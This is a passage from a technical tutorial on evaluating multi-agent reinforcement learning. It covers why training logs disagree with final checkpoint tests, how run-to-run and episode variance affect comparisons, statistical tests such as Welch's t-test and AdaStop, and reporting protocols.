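The training log cannot always show how well a single version of the policy performs. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) counts successes among the simulator copies that finish an episode during training and averages them over the last five epochs. This average mixes several versions of the policy, so scoring one version requires testing a saved checkpoint.

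The researcher then plays 1,000 new games with the peak checkpoint under the in-training settings. It wins 81% of them, with a margin of error of 2.4 points, so 9.6 points of the gap were luck.

The two test scripts differ in two ways. The final evaluation left exploration on, so each agent acted at random 5% of the time, and it stopped battles after 100 steps instead of 120. The researcher tests the peak checkpoint under each change.

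| Settings, 1,000 games each | Win rate |
|---|---|
| In-training settings | 81% |
| Exploration left on | 75% |
| Shorter time limit | 80% |
| Both changes | 74% |

The margin of error for a difference between two of these scores is about 3.6 points. Exploration therefore lowered the win rate, but the effect of the time limit is too small to detect. The separate drops add up to the seven-point drop from both together, so there is no sign of an interaction.

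Finally, the researcher tests the last five checkpoints, from 1,960,000 to 2,000,000 steps, under the in-training settings. Over 1,000 games each, they win 52%, 84%, 66%, 79% and 77%. Sampling error cannot produce differences that large, so the team's performance was unstable. The average is 72%, close to the 70% average of the last 20 in-training scores. Nobody picked these checkpoints for their scores, so a disagreement between the two averages would probably have meant that the re-tests missed one of the in-training settings.

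Luck thus accounts for 9.6 points of the gap, the test settings for 7, and the change of checkpoint for the remaining 4. The checkpoint figure is the least certain, because if training had ended 40,000 steps earlier, the final team would have won 52% of its games under the in-training settings instead of 77%.

The diagnosis takes 9,000 games, or about 450,000 steps. Most of these games are used to test the neighbouring checkpoints, so a researcher with a slow simulator should test those last and use fewer games for each.

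### Exploration and the choice of actions

Leaving exploration on usually lowers the score at every checkpoint, especially in large teams. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) measured the effect on three simulated robots. The gap in return between the noisy policy and the same policy without noise grew with the amount of noise used in training.

Turning exploration off for the test doesn't undo its effects on learning. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, agents that explored more during training cooperated less afterwards, even in tests without exploration. If a score stays low with exploration off, the problem is probably in the learned policy.

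The score of a policy that learns action probabilities can rise or fall depending on whether it samples its actions or always takes the most likely one. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, tested the same 48 PPO policies both ways on eight single-player video games with randomly generated levels. The scores below come from levels not used in training.

| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Likeliest action |
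|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, the policy scored five times as much as random play under one rule and about half as much under the other. In Fruitbot, taking the most likely action was better in all six runs. No correction factor can convert one kind of score into the other. Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes its most likely action may repeat a failing move indefinitely, while a sampling agent eventually tries something else. The experiments did not isolate this mechanism.

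A team can also score lower when its agents stop sampling their actions. Sharmin, Camur and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Shipment Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intermodal Freight Routing Under Hurricane Disruption*, trained ten freight hubs, each an agent, to send shipments through a simulated transport network during a storm. Their IPPO policy moved 262,090 units of freight with sampled actions and 208,602, or 20% less, when every hub took its most likely action. Sampling spread shipments with the same destination over several routes, which kept any one route from filling up.

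Software defaults can make the final evaluation choose actions differently from training. The *Evaluation Helper* in Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library, takes deterministic actions unless the user changes the setting, whereas PPO samples its actions during training. Keshari examined eleven published codebases that test on unseen levels and found that nine sampled actions without explicitly setting this in the code that runs the test. If many test episodes end at the time limit, or episodes from the same starting position repeat exactly, a researcher should check whether the test always takes the most likely action.

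### Scenarios, seeds, time limits and versions

A team may have overfit its training scenarios. If so, the same checkpoint, evaluated with the same settings, scores higher on training scenarios than on new ones, and the gap often widens as training continues. Keshari's Heist policies scored 4.42 on training levels and 2.88 on new ones after eight million steps. After 25 million steps, with more simulators running in parallel, they scored 6.94 and 3.00. Neither score on new levels was distinguishable from random play.

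Random seeds matter when they decide which scenarios the test contains. The video games in Keshari's study choose a fresh set of levels for each test unless the researcher fixes the seed. Keshari compared two network designs by testing the same Heist policies on three such sets. The p-value for the difference on new levels ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 depending on the set, so one test would have found a significant difference and another would not. If repeated scores vary more than sampling error predicts, that suggests the scenarios are changing between tests. If the scores agree to the last digit, the test is replaying the same episodes and provides no new evidence about the team.

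Different time limits show up in episode lengths. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) reports the average episode length and the reward per step alongside the return, so readers can see why two returns differ. Suppose a warehouse team earns 12.0 per episode in one test and 9.6 in another. If the episodes last 500 and 400 steps, the team earned 0.024 per step in both, and the time limit explains the gap. A drop in reward per step at the same episode length would suggest another cause. In StarCraft, a shorter limit turns slow wins into defeats, and many games end exactly at the limit.

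A different version of the environment can change the true value of every policy. *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) reports that two machines' builds of the same physics simulator differed by about $10^{-15}$ after one step, so a seed no longer reproduced the same training run. Rounding differences this small seldom affect an average over many episodes, but changes to the rules or to a unit's strength do.

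The easiest way to test for a version difference is to run a random policy in both set-ups. A random policy has no trained weights, memory or normalisation, so a clear difference in its scores must come from the environment or from how the software counts episodes.

### What the software feeds in and counts

Reward scaling changes the reported return without changing how the agents play. Stable-Baselines3 warns that its evaluation function records rewards and episode lengths as it receives them, even if environment wrappers have altered them. When scaling is the cause, returns usually differ by a constant factor while win rates agree.

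Gou and Lu list similar faults in the software that connects environments to learning algorithms. One library logged a single agent's return instead of the team's sum when several agents shared a network. If five agents each receive the full team reward, the logged figure is a fifth of the sum. Gymnasium 1.3 dropped the first reward of most episodes in one of its modes, a fault fixed in the next version. In a check where every episode should have returned 15 over five steps, it recorded many as 14 over four steps.

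Learning curves rarely reveal such faults. When Gou and Lu planted them in four single-agent tasks, a threshold on the learning curve caught at most one run in ten, unless every value was wrong. When they replaced every reward with zero on a pendulum task, the log showed 0, the best possible score, but the policies actually scored −1,196 or worse. A separate record of episodes, kept next to the environment, caught every fault in the log itself. If the final evaluation and the training curve still disagree after their settings match, researchers should compare that record with the training log.

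Normalisation statistics are the running averages and spreads that many algorithms use to rescale observations. A policy learns from observations rescaled with these statistics, so if the test loads the networks but not the statistics, the score can collapse at every late checkpoint. If the test keeps updating the statistics, the score may drift during the test.

Agents with recurrent networks carry a memory of the current episode, and the software has to clear it when a new episode starts. If it doesn't, the first episode in each simulator is normal and later ones are often worse. Plotting return against episode order shows both this fault and drifting statistics, which an overall average hides.

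Testing on parallel simulators over-represents short episodes when it stops after a fixed number of steps, and also when the software records the first episodes to finish. Suppose a team wins 70% of its games, with wins taking 60 steps and losses 25, and the software runs 100 games side by side until it has recorded 100 results. At step 25, about 30 games are lost and restart. At step 50, about nine of those restarted games are lost too. When the wins finish at step 60, the software records only 61 of them before reaching 100 results, so it reports a win rate of 61%. The recorded games are also shorter on average than the team's games overall. Stable-Baselines3 avoids this bias by dividing the episodes among the simulators in advance.

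### The freight-routing case

Sharmin and colleagues used two of these changes to trace a collapse in MAPPO's performance. In training, they capped each hub at routing ten shipments per step, because an uncapped episode produced about 150,000 decisions to learn from instead of 25,000. They removed the cap for testing, and queues grew to 50 to 150 shipments per hub. MAPPO had earned more reward than IPPO in training (3,085 against 2,907) but did much worse in the test.

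The main measure, the resilience index, is the freight a policy moves after the storm begins divided by what it would have moved at its own pre-storm rate. A value of 1 means the storm caused no loss. The table also gives the share of episodes in which the network regained its pre-storm level. All tests used 30 episodes.

| Training and test | Resilience index | Episodes that recovered | Freight moved |
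|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO, cap in training only | 1.044 | 100% | 262,090 |
| MAPPO, cap in training only | 0.811 | 30% | 211,235 |
| MAPPO, cap in training and test | 1.030 | – | – |
| MAPPO, no cap in either | 1.018 | 76.7% | 201,895 |

Restoring the cap in the test raised the index from 0.811 to 1.030 without changing the policy, which is strong evidence that the longer queues caused the collapse. Retraining without the cap also supports this explanation, although the new policy could differ for other reasons. The 30 seeds varied the test episodes but did not vary the training.

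The cap does not explain why MAPPO moved less freight than IPPO. After retraining, MAPPO's index had recovered, but MAPPO moved 4% less freight than before and 23% less than IPPO. The index can't measure the gap between MAPPO and IPPO because it compares each policy with its own earlier performance, so a policy that moves little freight throughout can still score 1. Sharmin and colleagues report only the index for the test with capped queues.

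They suspect that the remaining gap comes from MAPPO's critic, which receives the state of the network only once per step, although the hubs send many shipments within a step and use up capacity as they go. That is plausible, but they did not test a critic with more up-to-date information. IPPO was trained with the same cap and performed well in testing without it, so a mismatch between training and testing can reverse the ranking of two algorithms instead of lowering both scores equally.

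### The AssemblyGrid case

*AssemblyGrid v1* describes a disagreement that is harder to trace. In its environment, robots on a grid pass parts to one another, assemble products and deliver them. The study trained IPPO, MAPPO and QMIX on nine scenarios with ten seeds each, for a total of 270 runs, and tested each run's final policy on 50 production problems not used in training.

Several QMIX training curves improved for a time, but 84 of its 90 final policies delivered nothing in the test. QMIX's best average in any scenario was 0.18 products, compared with 22.98 for MAPPO in the same scenario. In the easiest scenario that requires robots to team up, QMIX averaged 0.03 products, while robots choosing random legal actions averaged 1.28.

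The test differed from the training curves in three ways. Agents sampled their actions in training (for QMIX, this meant random exploration) but took the highest-scoring legal action in the test. The test used new production problems. Each run had also trained on five problems one after another, so the end of its curve covered only the fifth.

With these settings and this amount of training, QMIX did end with policies that almost always failed the test. The training records also suggest that learning itself broke down. The temporal-difference loss, which measures the gap between the predicted values and their learning targets, rose more than tenfold in 70 of the 90 runs. Typical value estimates grew tenfold to a hundredfold or more. This resembles the runaway overestimation that Pan and colleagues observed in QMIX. The AssemblyGrid version did not use Double Q-learning, a standard correction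 for overestimation.

QMIX may have found a good policy during training, but the study kept no intermediate checkpoints, so nobody can test the teams from the period when the curves were rising. It is also unclear how skilled those teams were. Over the first three quarters of training, QMIX's agents went from choosing all their actions at random to choosing 5% of them at random. Random legal actions can deliver some products, so part of the later decline may come from less random play rather than lost skill.

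IPPO and MAPPO also scored below their late training curves, IPPO in four scenarios and MAPPO in one. The action rule may be the cause, since taking the most likely action reduced the freight-routing IPPO policy's throughput by 20%. Unfamiliar production problems may also be a cause. The final policies still exist, so a researcher could separate the two causes by running them on the 50 test problems with sampled actions, and then on their own training problems with the most likely actions. Measuring QMIX's peak performance would require new training runs with regular checkpoints.

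## Comparing algorithms across training runs

Testing one team on a million games measures that team's win rate almost exactly, but it doesn't show how good the algorithm is, because another random seed could have produced a much better or worse team. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann et al., 2023) compares an algorithm to a subspecies of rat and a training run to one animal. Sending the same rat through a maze a thousand times is a poor way to learn about the subspecies. Training runs differ because their networks start from different random weights and each team learns from different experience.

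### Two sources of variance

Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of the team that run $i$ produces, under whatever checkpoint rule the researcher uses, and $\mu$ the average of $\mu_i$ over all possible seeds. The return of test episode $j$ in run $i$ is then

$$G_{ij} = \mu + (\mu_i - \mu) + (G_{ij} - \mu_i)$$

The first bracket is the luck of the run, with variance $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$. The second is the luck of the episode, with variance $\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2$ when averaged over runs. Averaging $n$ episodes from one run divides the episode variance by $n$, but leaves the run's luck untouched because all $n$ episodes share it. The two kinds of luck are uncorrelated, so the variance of one run's score is $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{ep}}^2/n$. Averaging over $R$ independent runs divides all of this by $R$:

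$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean score}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{Rn}$$

Running more test episodes reduces only the noise from evaluation, not the variation between training runs. If the true win rates of an algorithm's runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, the mean of five runs has a standard error of about 4.5 points even with unlimited test games.

Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, derived the same formula and measured both parts for a single agent that learns to control simulated bodies from images. They used ten runs with ten test episodes each. The last three columns are calculated by putting their variances into the formula.

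| Task | Between-run variance | Episode variance | Standard error, 10 runs × 10 episodes | 10 runs × 100 episodes | 20 runs × 10 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 80,003 | 1,922 | 90 | 89 | 63 |
| Hopper | 9,774 | 451 | 31 | 31 | 22 |
| Finger turn | 55,216 | 143,763 | 83 | 75 | 59 |
| Acrobot | 5,711 | 11,183 | 26 | 24 | 18 |
| Reacher | 35,232 | 176,212 | 73 | 61 | 51 |

Even on reacher, where the reward from a single episode is very noisy, using ten times as many test episodes helped less than doubling the number of training runs. On walker, the extra episodes made almost no difference. Several walker runs failed to learn early in training and never recovered, and testing those runs on more episodes only confirms that they failed.

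Runs probably differ less in general than these results suggest, because Bjorck and colleagues chose the five tasks with the highest relative variance. Ten runs are also too few to estimate the between-run variance well. In a larger experiment with 40 runs of the same agent, walker scores had a standard deviation of 350, which implies a variance about 50% higher than in the table.

In more recent single-agent work, differences between training runs also added more variance than evaluation noise. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained networks with and without memory to find and pick up a ball on a small grid, with 30 training runs for each type. Every saved network replayed the test maps three times. With one episode on each of 64 maps, evaluation noise made up 16% of the variance between final scores for the network with memory and 37% for the one without. Removing all evaluation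 noise would cut the standard deviation by 8% and 21%, respectively.

Evaluation noise matters more if the researcher reduces each run to a yes or no. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether a run had "acquired" the task, meaning that two successive in-training scores passed a threshold. Evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance in this yes-or-no result, because a small error near the threshold changes the result. Detecting a ten-point gap took about ten paired runs using final success rates and about a hundred using the yes-or-no results.

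Between-run variance also depends on how well the algorithm works. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) points out that a method that fails every time has little variance between seeds. QMIX in the robot-assembly benchmark is an extreme case, since 84 of its 90 final teams delivered nothing. A low spread between runs is therefore not good in itself, and a pilot of a badly tuned algorithm can't predict the spread after tuning.

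The measurements above all come from single agents, but we can calculate the maximum evaluation noise for teams scored by win rate. A win rate measured over 320 games has a standard error of at most 2.8 percentage points. If an algorithm's win rates vary across training runs by much more than that, the variation comes mostly from real differences between the trained teams. In the infrastructure benchmark of Leroy and colleagues, 10,000 episodes measured a checkpoint's performance to within 1%, so almost any visible spread between seeds is due to differences in true performance.

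Researchers can estimate both variances from their own results. The variance of episode returns within a run, averaged over runs, estimates $\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2$. The variance of the run scores, minus $\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2/n$, estimates $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Since runs usually cost far more than test games, the practical question is how to split the computing time. Suppose a training run costs $C$ and a test episode costs $c$. A budget $T$ then pays for $R = T/(C + nc)$ runs, and the variance of the mean score becomes

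$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{n}\right)(C + nc)$$

After multiplying out, only two terms depend on $n$. One is $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2\,c\,n$, which grows with $n$, and the other is $\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2\,C/n$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal:

$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2} \times \frac{C}{c}}$$

The budget has dropped out, so a researcher with more computing time should spend it on more runs and keep $n$ the same.

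For example, if an algorithm has an average win rate of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across runs, then $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 = 0.01$ and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2 = 0.20$. On a slow simulator, a 50-step game takes one second, so two million training steps take 40,000 seconds, and network updates add another two hours. A run takes as long as 47,200 test games, and the best $n$ is about 970. On a simulator a thousand times faster, the updates still take two hours, so a run takes as long as 7.24 million test games, and the best $n$ is about 12,000. The table shows what 125 hours of computing allows, counting only whole runs.

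| Test games per run | Slow simulator: runs | Standard error | Fast simulator: runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 9 | 4.2 points | 62 | 1.6 points |
| 320 | 9 | 3.4 | 62 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 3.4 | 62 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 3.8 | 62 | 1.3 |

The exact number of test games matters little near the optimum. On the slow simulator, 320 games are almost as good as 1,000, but playing 10,000 leaves enough compute for two fewer training runs. On the fast simulator, 10,000 games take ten seconds.

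The best number of test games is larger when the runs' true win rates are closer together. If they differed by only 2 points, it would be about 5,000 on the slow simulator. But with very few runs, the formula undervalues an extra run because the confidence interval has to allow for uncertainty about the spread between runs. A 95% interval extends 2.3 standard errors either side of the mean with ten runs, 2.8 with five and 4.3 with three.

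### One number per run

Counting test episodes as if each came from a separate training run is a serious mistake when comparing algorithms. If a researcher trains two algorithms five times each and plays 100 games with every final team, each algorithm has 500 test games but only five independent training runs.

| Algorithm | Wins in 100 games, run by run | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85, 58, 77, 69, 81 | 370 of 500 |
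| B | 60, 71, 48, 75, 56 | 310 of 500 |

A wins 74% of its games and B wins 62%. If the researcher treats the 500 games per algorithm as independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points. The gap is then 4.1 standard errors, and the p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the algorithms were equally good) is 0.00004.

The games are not independent, because all 100 games of a run share the same team, and A's worst team did worse than three of B's. The right analysis averages each run's test episodes and compares A's five averages with B's five. The standard error is then 6.9 points and the p-value is 0.12. The 95% interval for A's advantage runs from −4 to 28 points, so A may well be better, but the experiment has not shown it.

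If both algorithms were identical, with an average win rate of 70% and a spread of 10 points between runs, the pooled analysis would find a "significant" difference in 41% of experiments of this size, instead of the intended 5%. With 1,000 games per run, it would do so 78% of the time, because the extra games shrink the calculated error but barely change the real error.

Counting successive checkpoints as separate samples causes the same error. The last ten evaluations from each of five runs give 50 scores, but a run that has settled on a poor strategy contributes ten poor scores. A researcher can average each run's ten scores into a final metric, as long as each average counts as one sample.

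Gupta and Lee (2026) describe the correct procedure in *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning*. They average the episodes within each run, then average over ten runs, and treat neither episodes nor checkpoints as independent. They also note that the shaded bands on their curves show one standard deviation across runs, which is much wider than the uncertainty in the mean.

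### Testing two algorithms on one task

For one task, the usual tool is Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both algorithms are equally variable. With $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$ as the average run scores, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ as their standard deviations,

$$t = \frac{\bar x_1 - \bar x_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1^2}{R_1} + \dfrac{s_2^2}{R_2}}}, \qquad \nu \approx \frac{\left(\dfrac{s_1^2}{R_1} + \dfrac{s_2^2}{R_2}\right)^2}{\dfrac{s_1^4}{R_1^2(R_1-1)} + \dfrac{s_2^4}{R_2^2(R_2-1)}}$$

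Software compares $t$ with Student's t-distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom, which has wider tails when there are few runs. In the example above, $t$ is 1.74 with 8 degrees of freedom.

A result of "no significant difference" means little unless the experiment could have detected one. Its power is the probability of detecting a true difference of size $\delta$. For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of runs per algorithm is roughly

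$$R \approx \frac{15.7\left(\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{ep}}^2/n\right)}{\delta^2}$$

With a spread of 10 points between runs, detecting a 10-point difference between algorithms takes about 26 runs per algorithm with 32 test games per run, 17 with 320, and 16 even with unlimited games. Detecting a 5-point difference takes four times as many runs.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, did a power analysis for two versions of DDPG on Half-Cheetah. A pilot with five runs of each version gave averages of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990, and Welch's test gave a p-value of 0.1. They calculated that five runs each would miss a true difference of 1,382 51% of the time, and that ten would miss it 19% of the time. When they ran ten of each, the p-value fell to 0.0037.

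The 51% and 19% figures match a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would need about 13 runs for the same power.

The paper also shows that comparing algorithms on five runs each can easily mislead. A comparison of two sets of five runs gave a p-value of 0.031, even though both sets came from the same algorithm with the same settings.

A power analysis relies on a standard deviation estimated from pilot runs, and small pilots underestimate it on average, sometimes badly. In one example from Colas and colleagues, an unlucky five-run pilot would lead a researcher to plan 7 runs when 17 are needed. They therefore recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than many comparisons need in total. Researchers can use fewer pilot runs if they take the standard deviation from published runs on the same task, or plan for a larger one than the pilot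 shows.

Other tests rarely improve on Welch's t-test. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared six tests on artificial score distributions and on 192 runs each of SAC and TD3. The bootstrap test, which redraws runs from the observed ones, gave too many false positives with small samples. They advise against using it with fewer than 50 runs, or the permutation test, which shuffles the algorithm labels, with fewer than ten. Two tests of medians gave false positives more than 10% of the time when both algorithms had two-peaked scores with unequal spreads. Cooperative results can easily look like this if some teams learn to coordinate and others don't.

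Five runs are reasonable for describing how well one method does, but too few for ranking similar methods. According to the 2019 guide, telling SAC from TD3 with 80% power takes 10 to 15 runs each, and Sigaud recommends at least 15 in the lecture slides *Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning*. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for learning under safety constraints, ran 20 seeds on eight tasks and found that confidence intervals narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. It concludes that seeds beyond five add little on most tasks, although it reports ten.

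### Adding runs until the answer is clear

A researcher who can't predict the spread may want to start with a few runs and add more if necessary. Repeating an ordinary test after each batch and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 produces too many false positives, because every look is another chance for luck. Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023), in *AdaStop*, designed a test that allows for the repeated looks:

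1. The researcher fixes a batch size $N$, a maximum number of batches $K$ and an overall error rate, usually 5%.
2. Each algorithm trains $N$ times, and each run supplies one score.
3. The software computes the difference between the algorithms' total scores, then shuffles the algorithm labels within each batch many times to see how large a difference chance alone produces.
4. If the real difference exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, the test stops and declares a difference. The threshold is strict enough that the false positives over all $K$ looks add up to no more than 5%.
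5. Otherwise each algorithm trains $N$ more times. After $K$ batches without a decision, the test reports no difference.

If runs are added in batches of five and the results are checked at most six times, the test can stop after the first batch only if every run of one algorithm beats every run of the other. SAC met this condition against three other algorithms on HalfCheetah. When two algorithms performed similarly, the test used all 30 runs.

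On the SAC and TD3 scores from the 2019 guide, batches of four with at most five looks reached 82% power with about 12 runs per algorithm on average, compared with 15 for the fixed-size tests. The saving is modest, and researchers still need to be able to run the maximum number. Mathieu and colleagues advise that $N \times K$ should be at least 30, because with small samples the test responds to any difference between two distributions, not only a difference in their averages.

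AdaStop can also compare several algorithms at once. Comparing eight algorithms in pairs takes 28 tests, and if all eight were equally good, a 5% error rate would produce 1.4 false differences on average. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error rate by the number of tests, here to 0.0018. AdaStop limits the chance of even one false difference with a less conservative procedure. It works on one task at a time and assumes each run has had enough test episodes.

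### Comparing over many tasks

Benchmarks usually contain many tasks with only a few runs on each. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) introduces tools for this case. They all start from scores normalised to a common scale across tasks, for example with 0 for a random policy and 1 for a reference player.

The stratified bootstrap gives a confidence interval for an average over tasks. For each task, the software randomly draws as many runs as the experiment had, with replacement, and then computes the overall score. It repeats both steps thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling five runs on a single task is unreliable, but five runs on each of ten tasks give 50 scores to draw from. In tests on 26 Atari games, the intervals were reliable with about ten runs per task and too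 narrow with three.

The interquartile mean pools the run scores from all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Unlike the mean, it can't be dominated by a single extreme score. It also takes far fewer runs to estimate precisely than the median, which took 50 to 100 runs per game on the Atari benchmark.

The interquartile mean can hide failed runs, which is a serious drawback in cooperative learning. Suppose an algorithm's teams win 90% of their games in four out of five runs and never learn to cooperate in the fifth. The mean is 72%, but the interquartile mean is 90%, because the failed runs all fall in the lowest quarter, which the interquartile mean leaves out. An algorithm that reliably wins 80% would look worse by this measure. Bjorck and colleagues avoided it because they wanted to study failed runs. Researchers who use it should also report the mean or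 the share of failed runs.

The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of algorithm A beats a random run of algorithm B on the same task, averaged over tasks. It is estimated by comparing every run of A with every run of B. In the five-run example, A's team did better in 20 of 25 pairs, or 80%. The measure works without normalisation, but does not show how large the improvement is. When Agarwal and colleagues applied it to published claims on the Procgen games, many of the claimed improvements were only 50% to 70% likely.

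They also advise against significance tests, because "significant" doesn't show the size of an effect, and readers often take "not significant" to mean "equal". Colas and colleagues recommend such tests. The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems, because Welch's method also gives a confidence interval for the difference, which shows the size of the effect and whether it could be zero.

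### Shared test scenarios and shared seeds

Giving two algorithms the same test scenarios cancels the luck of an easy or hard draw, just as it does when comparing two checkpoints. Reveron-Fonseca's analysis shows how much variance is left. With $R$ training runs, $M$ maps and $k$ episodes per map, the variance of an algorithm's average score is

$$\frac{1}{R}\left(\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{fit}}^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{replay}}^2}{Mk}\right) + \frac{\sigma_{\text{map}}^2}{M}$$

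The last term arises because some maps are harder for every team. It does not shrink with more seeds, but it cancels from the difference between two algorithms evaluated on the same maps. The terms in brackets remain because teams from different runs still differ in quality ($\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$), find different maps easy ($\sigma_{\text{fit}}^2$), and get different results when they replay a map ($\sigma_{\text{replay}}^2$).

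In the disaster-relief study by Chowdhury and colleagues, scores varied so much between scenarios that testing two algorithms on separate sets of 20 would add an error of 0.024 to the difference in the fraction of demand met, however many runs each algorithm had. Testing both on the same scenarios removes the part of this error that comes from some scenarios being harder for both algorithms. But if some scenarios suit one algorithm in particular, a conclusion from 20 of them may still not hold for others.

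Sharing the training seed is less dependable. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, studied a simulated economy in which a government sets taxes for 100 households, and compared governments that could and could not also pay a basic income. With the same seed for both versions, the variance of the average difference over $R$ seeds is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_0}{R}$$

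where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations of the two versions' scores and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Over 22 seeds, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. For one measure of inequality, pairing narrowed the interval for the effect from between −0.097 and 0.018 to between −0.052 and −0.027.

Those two versions used the same learning algorithm and differed in one policy option. Sharma suggests that each seed led both versions to the same kind of tax system. Two different algorithms have much less in common, so sharing a seed may not make their results correlated. Bjorck and colleagues found almost no correlation even between runs of one algorithm that shared their initial weights and first experience.

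If the correlation is zero, pairing makes the interval 20% wider with five seeds, because a paired test has four degrees of freedom instead of about eight. Researchers should therefore decide whether to pair runs before seeing the results, and preferably pair them only when comparing variants of one algorithm.

### A complete comparison under two checkpoint rules

Suppose a researcher compares an unstable algorithm A with a steadier algorithm B on one StarCraft map, with six runs each. The absolute metric is computed from 320 new games played by each run's best checkpoint. The final metric is the average of each run's last ten in-training evaluations, with 32 games each.

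| Run | A, absolute | B, absolute | A, final | B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 80% | 71% | 79% |
| 2 | 91% | 84% | 82% | 83% |
| 3 | 79% | 76% | 55% | 74% |
| 4 | 86% | 81% | 74% | 80% |
| 5 | 93% | 79% | 80% | 76% |
| 6 | 85% | 86% | 64% | 82% |
| Average | 87.0% | 81.0% | 71.0% | 79.0% |
| Standard deviation | 4.9 | 3.6 | 10.2 | 3.5 |

On the absolute metric, A leads by 6 points. The standard error is $\sqrt{4.94^2/6 + 3.58^2/6}$, or 2.5 points, so $t$ is 2.41 with about 9 degrees of freedom. The p-value is 0.04, the 95% interval for the lead is 0.4 to 11.6 points, and A's probability of improvement is 83%. The two algorithms' separate intervals overlap (82% to 92% for A and 77% to 85% for B) even though the interval for the lead excludes zero, so the researcher has to compute an interval for the difference.

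More test games would improve this comparison only slightly. Sampling error from playing 320 games per run accounts for about 3.5 of the 24.4 squared points of variance between A's scores, and 4.8 of the 12.8 between B's. Unlimited games would cut the standard error of the difference between A and B from 2.5 points to 2.2, while twelve runs of each algorithm instead of six would cut it to about 1.8.

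On the final metric, B leads by 8 points, with a standard error of 4.4 points because A's runs now differ so much. This gives $t = 1.83$ with about 6 degrees of freedom, a p-value of 0.12, and an interval for B's lead of −3 to 19 points. A's probability of improvement falls to 24%.

Both analyses are correct. A finds better teams during training but often loses them, so it is probably the better choice for someone who can save and test checkpoints. B looks better for someone who has to use the final team, but six runs are too few to be confident.

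A comparison should score both algorithms by the same rule, but published comparisons have not always done so. Agarwal and colleagues describe an algorithm called CURL that appeared to beat an older one, DER, on the Atari benchmark. CURL's score was based on a maximum over evaluations, while DER's was based on performance at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, DER's result was far higher than CURL's published one.

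## Reporting the evaluation and judging published results

Agarwal and colleagues could correct the comparison between CURL and DER because they knew which scoring rule produced each number. Readers of papers on cooperative multi-agent learning often don't know the scoring rule, the number of test episodes or the interval between tests. Gorsane and colleagues proposed their protocol in 2022 so that papers would report these details, and several software libraries now store results in its accompanying format.

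### The protocol and its reasons

| Item | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training length | 2 million steps for off-policy algorithms, 20 million for on-policy ones | 2 million was the most common length, and on-policy algorithms need more experience |
| Training runs | 10 | Agarwal and colleagues recommend it |
| In-training evaluation | 32 episodes every 10,000 steps | The most common combination |
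| Score | Return, plus the environment's own measure | Every environment has a return |
| Final evaluation | 320 episodes with the best joint policy found in training | One checkpoint needs a longer test than an average over several |
| Scale | Returns normalised to between 0 and 1 on each task | Researchers can then average over tasks |
| Summary over tasks | Interquartile mean and related measures, with 95% bootstrap intervals | Each task has few runs |

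Off-policy algorithms such as QMIX store experience and can learn from each game many times, while on-policy algorithms such as MAPPO learn only from games that the current policy has just played. In their preprint, Gorsane and colleagues therefore give on-policy algorithms ten times as many training steps. They took this factor from Papoudakis and colleagues, and they note that the longer training usually takes little extra time on modern simulators. The conference version gives two million steps for every algorithm, so two papers can both follow the protocol and train MAPPO for very different numbers of steps.

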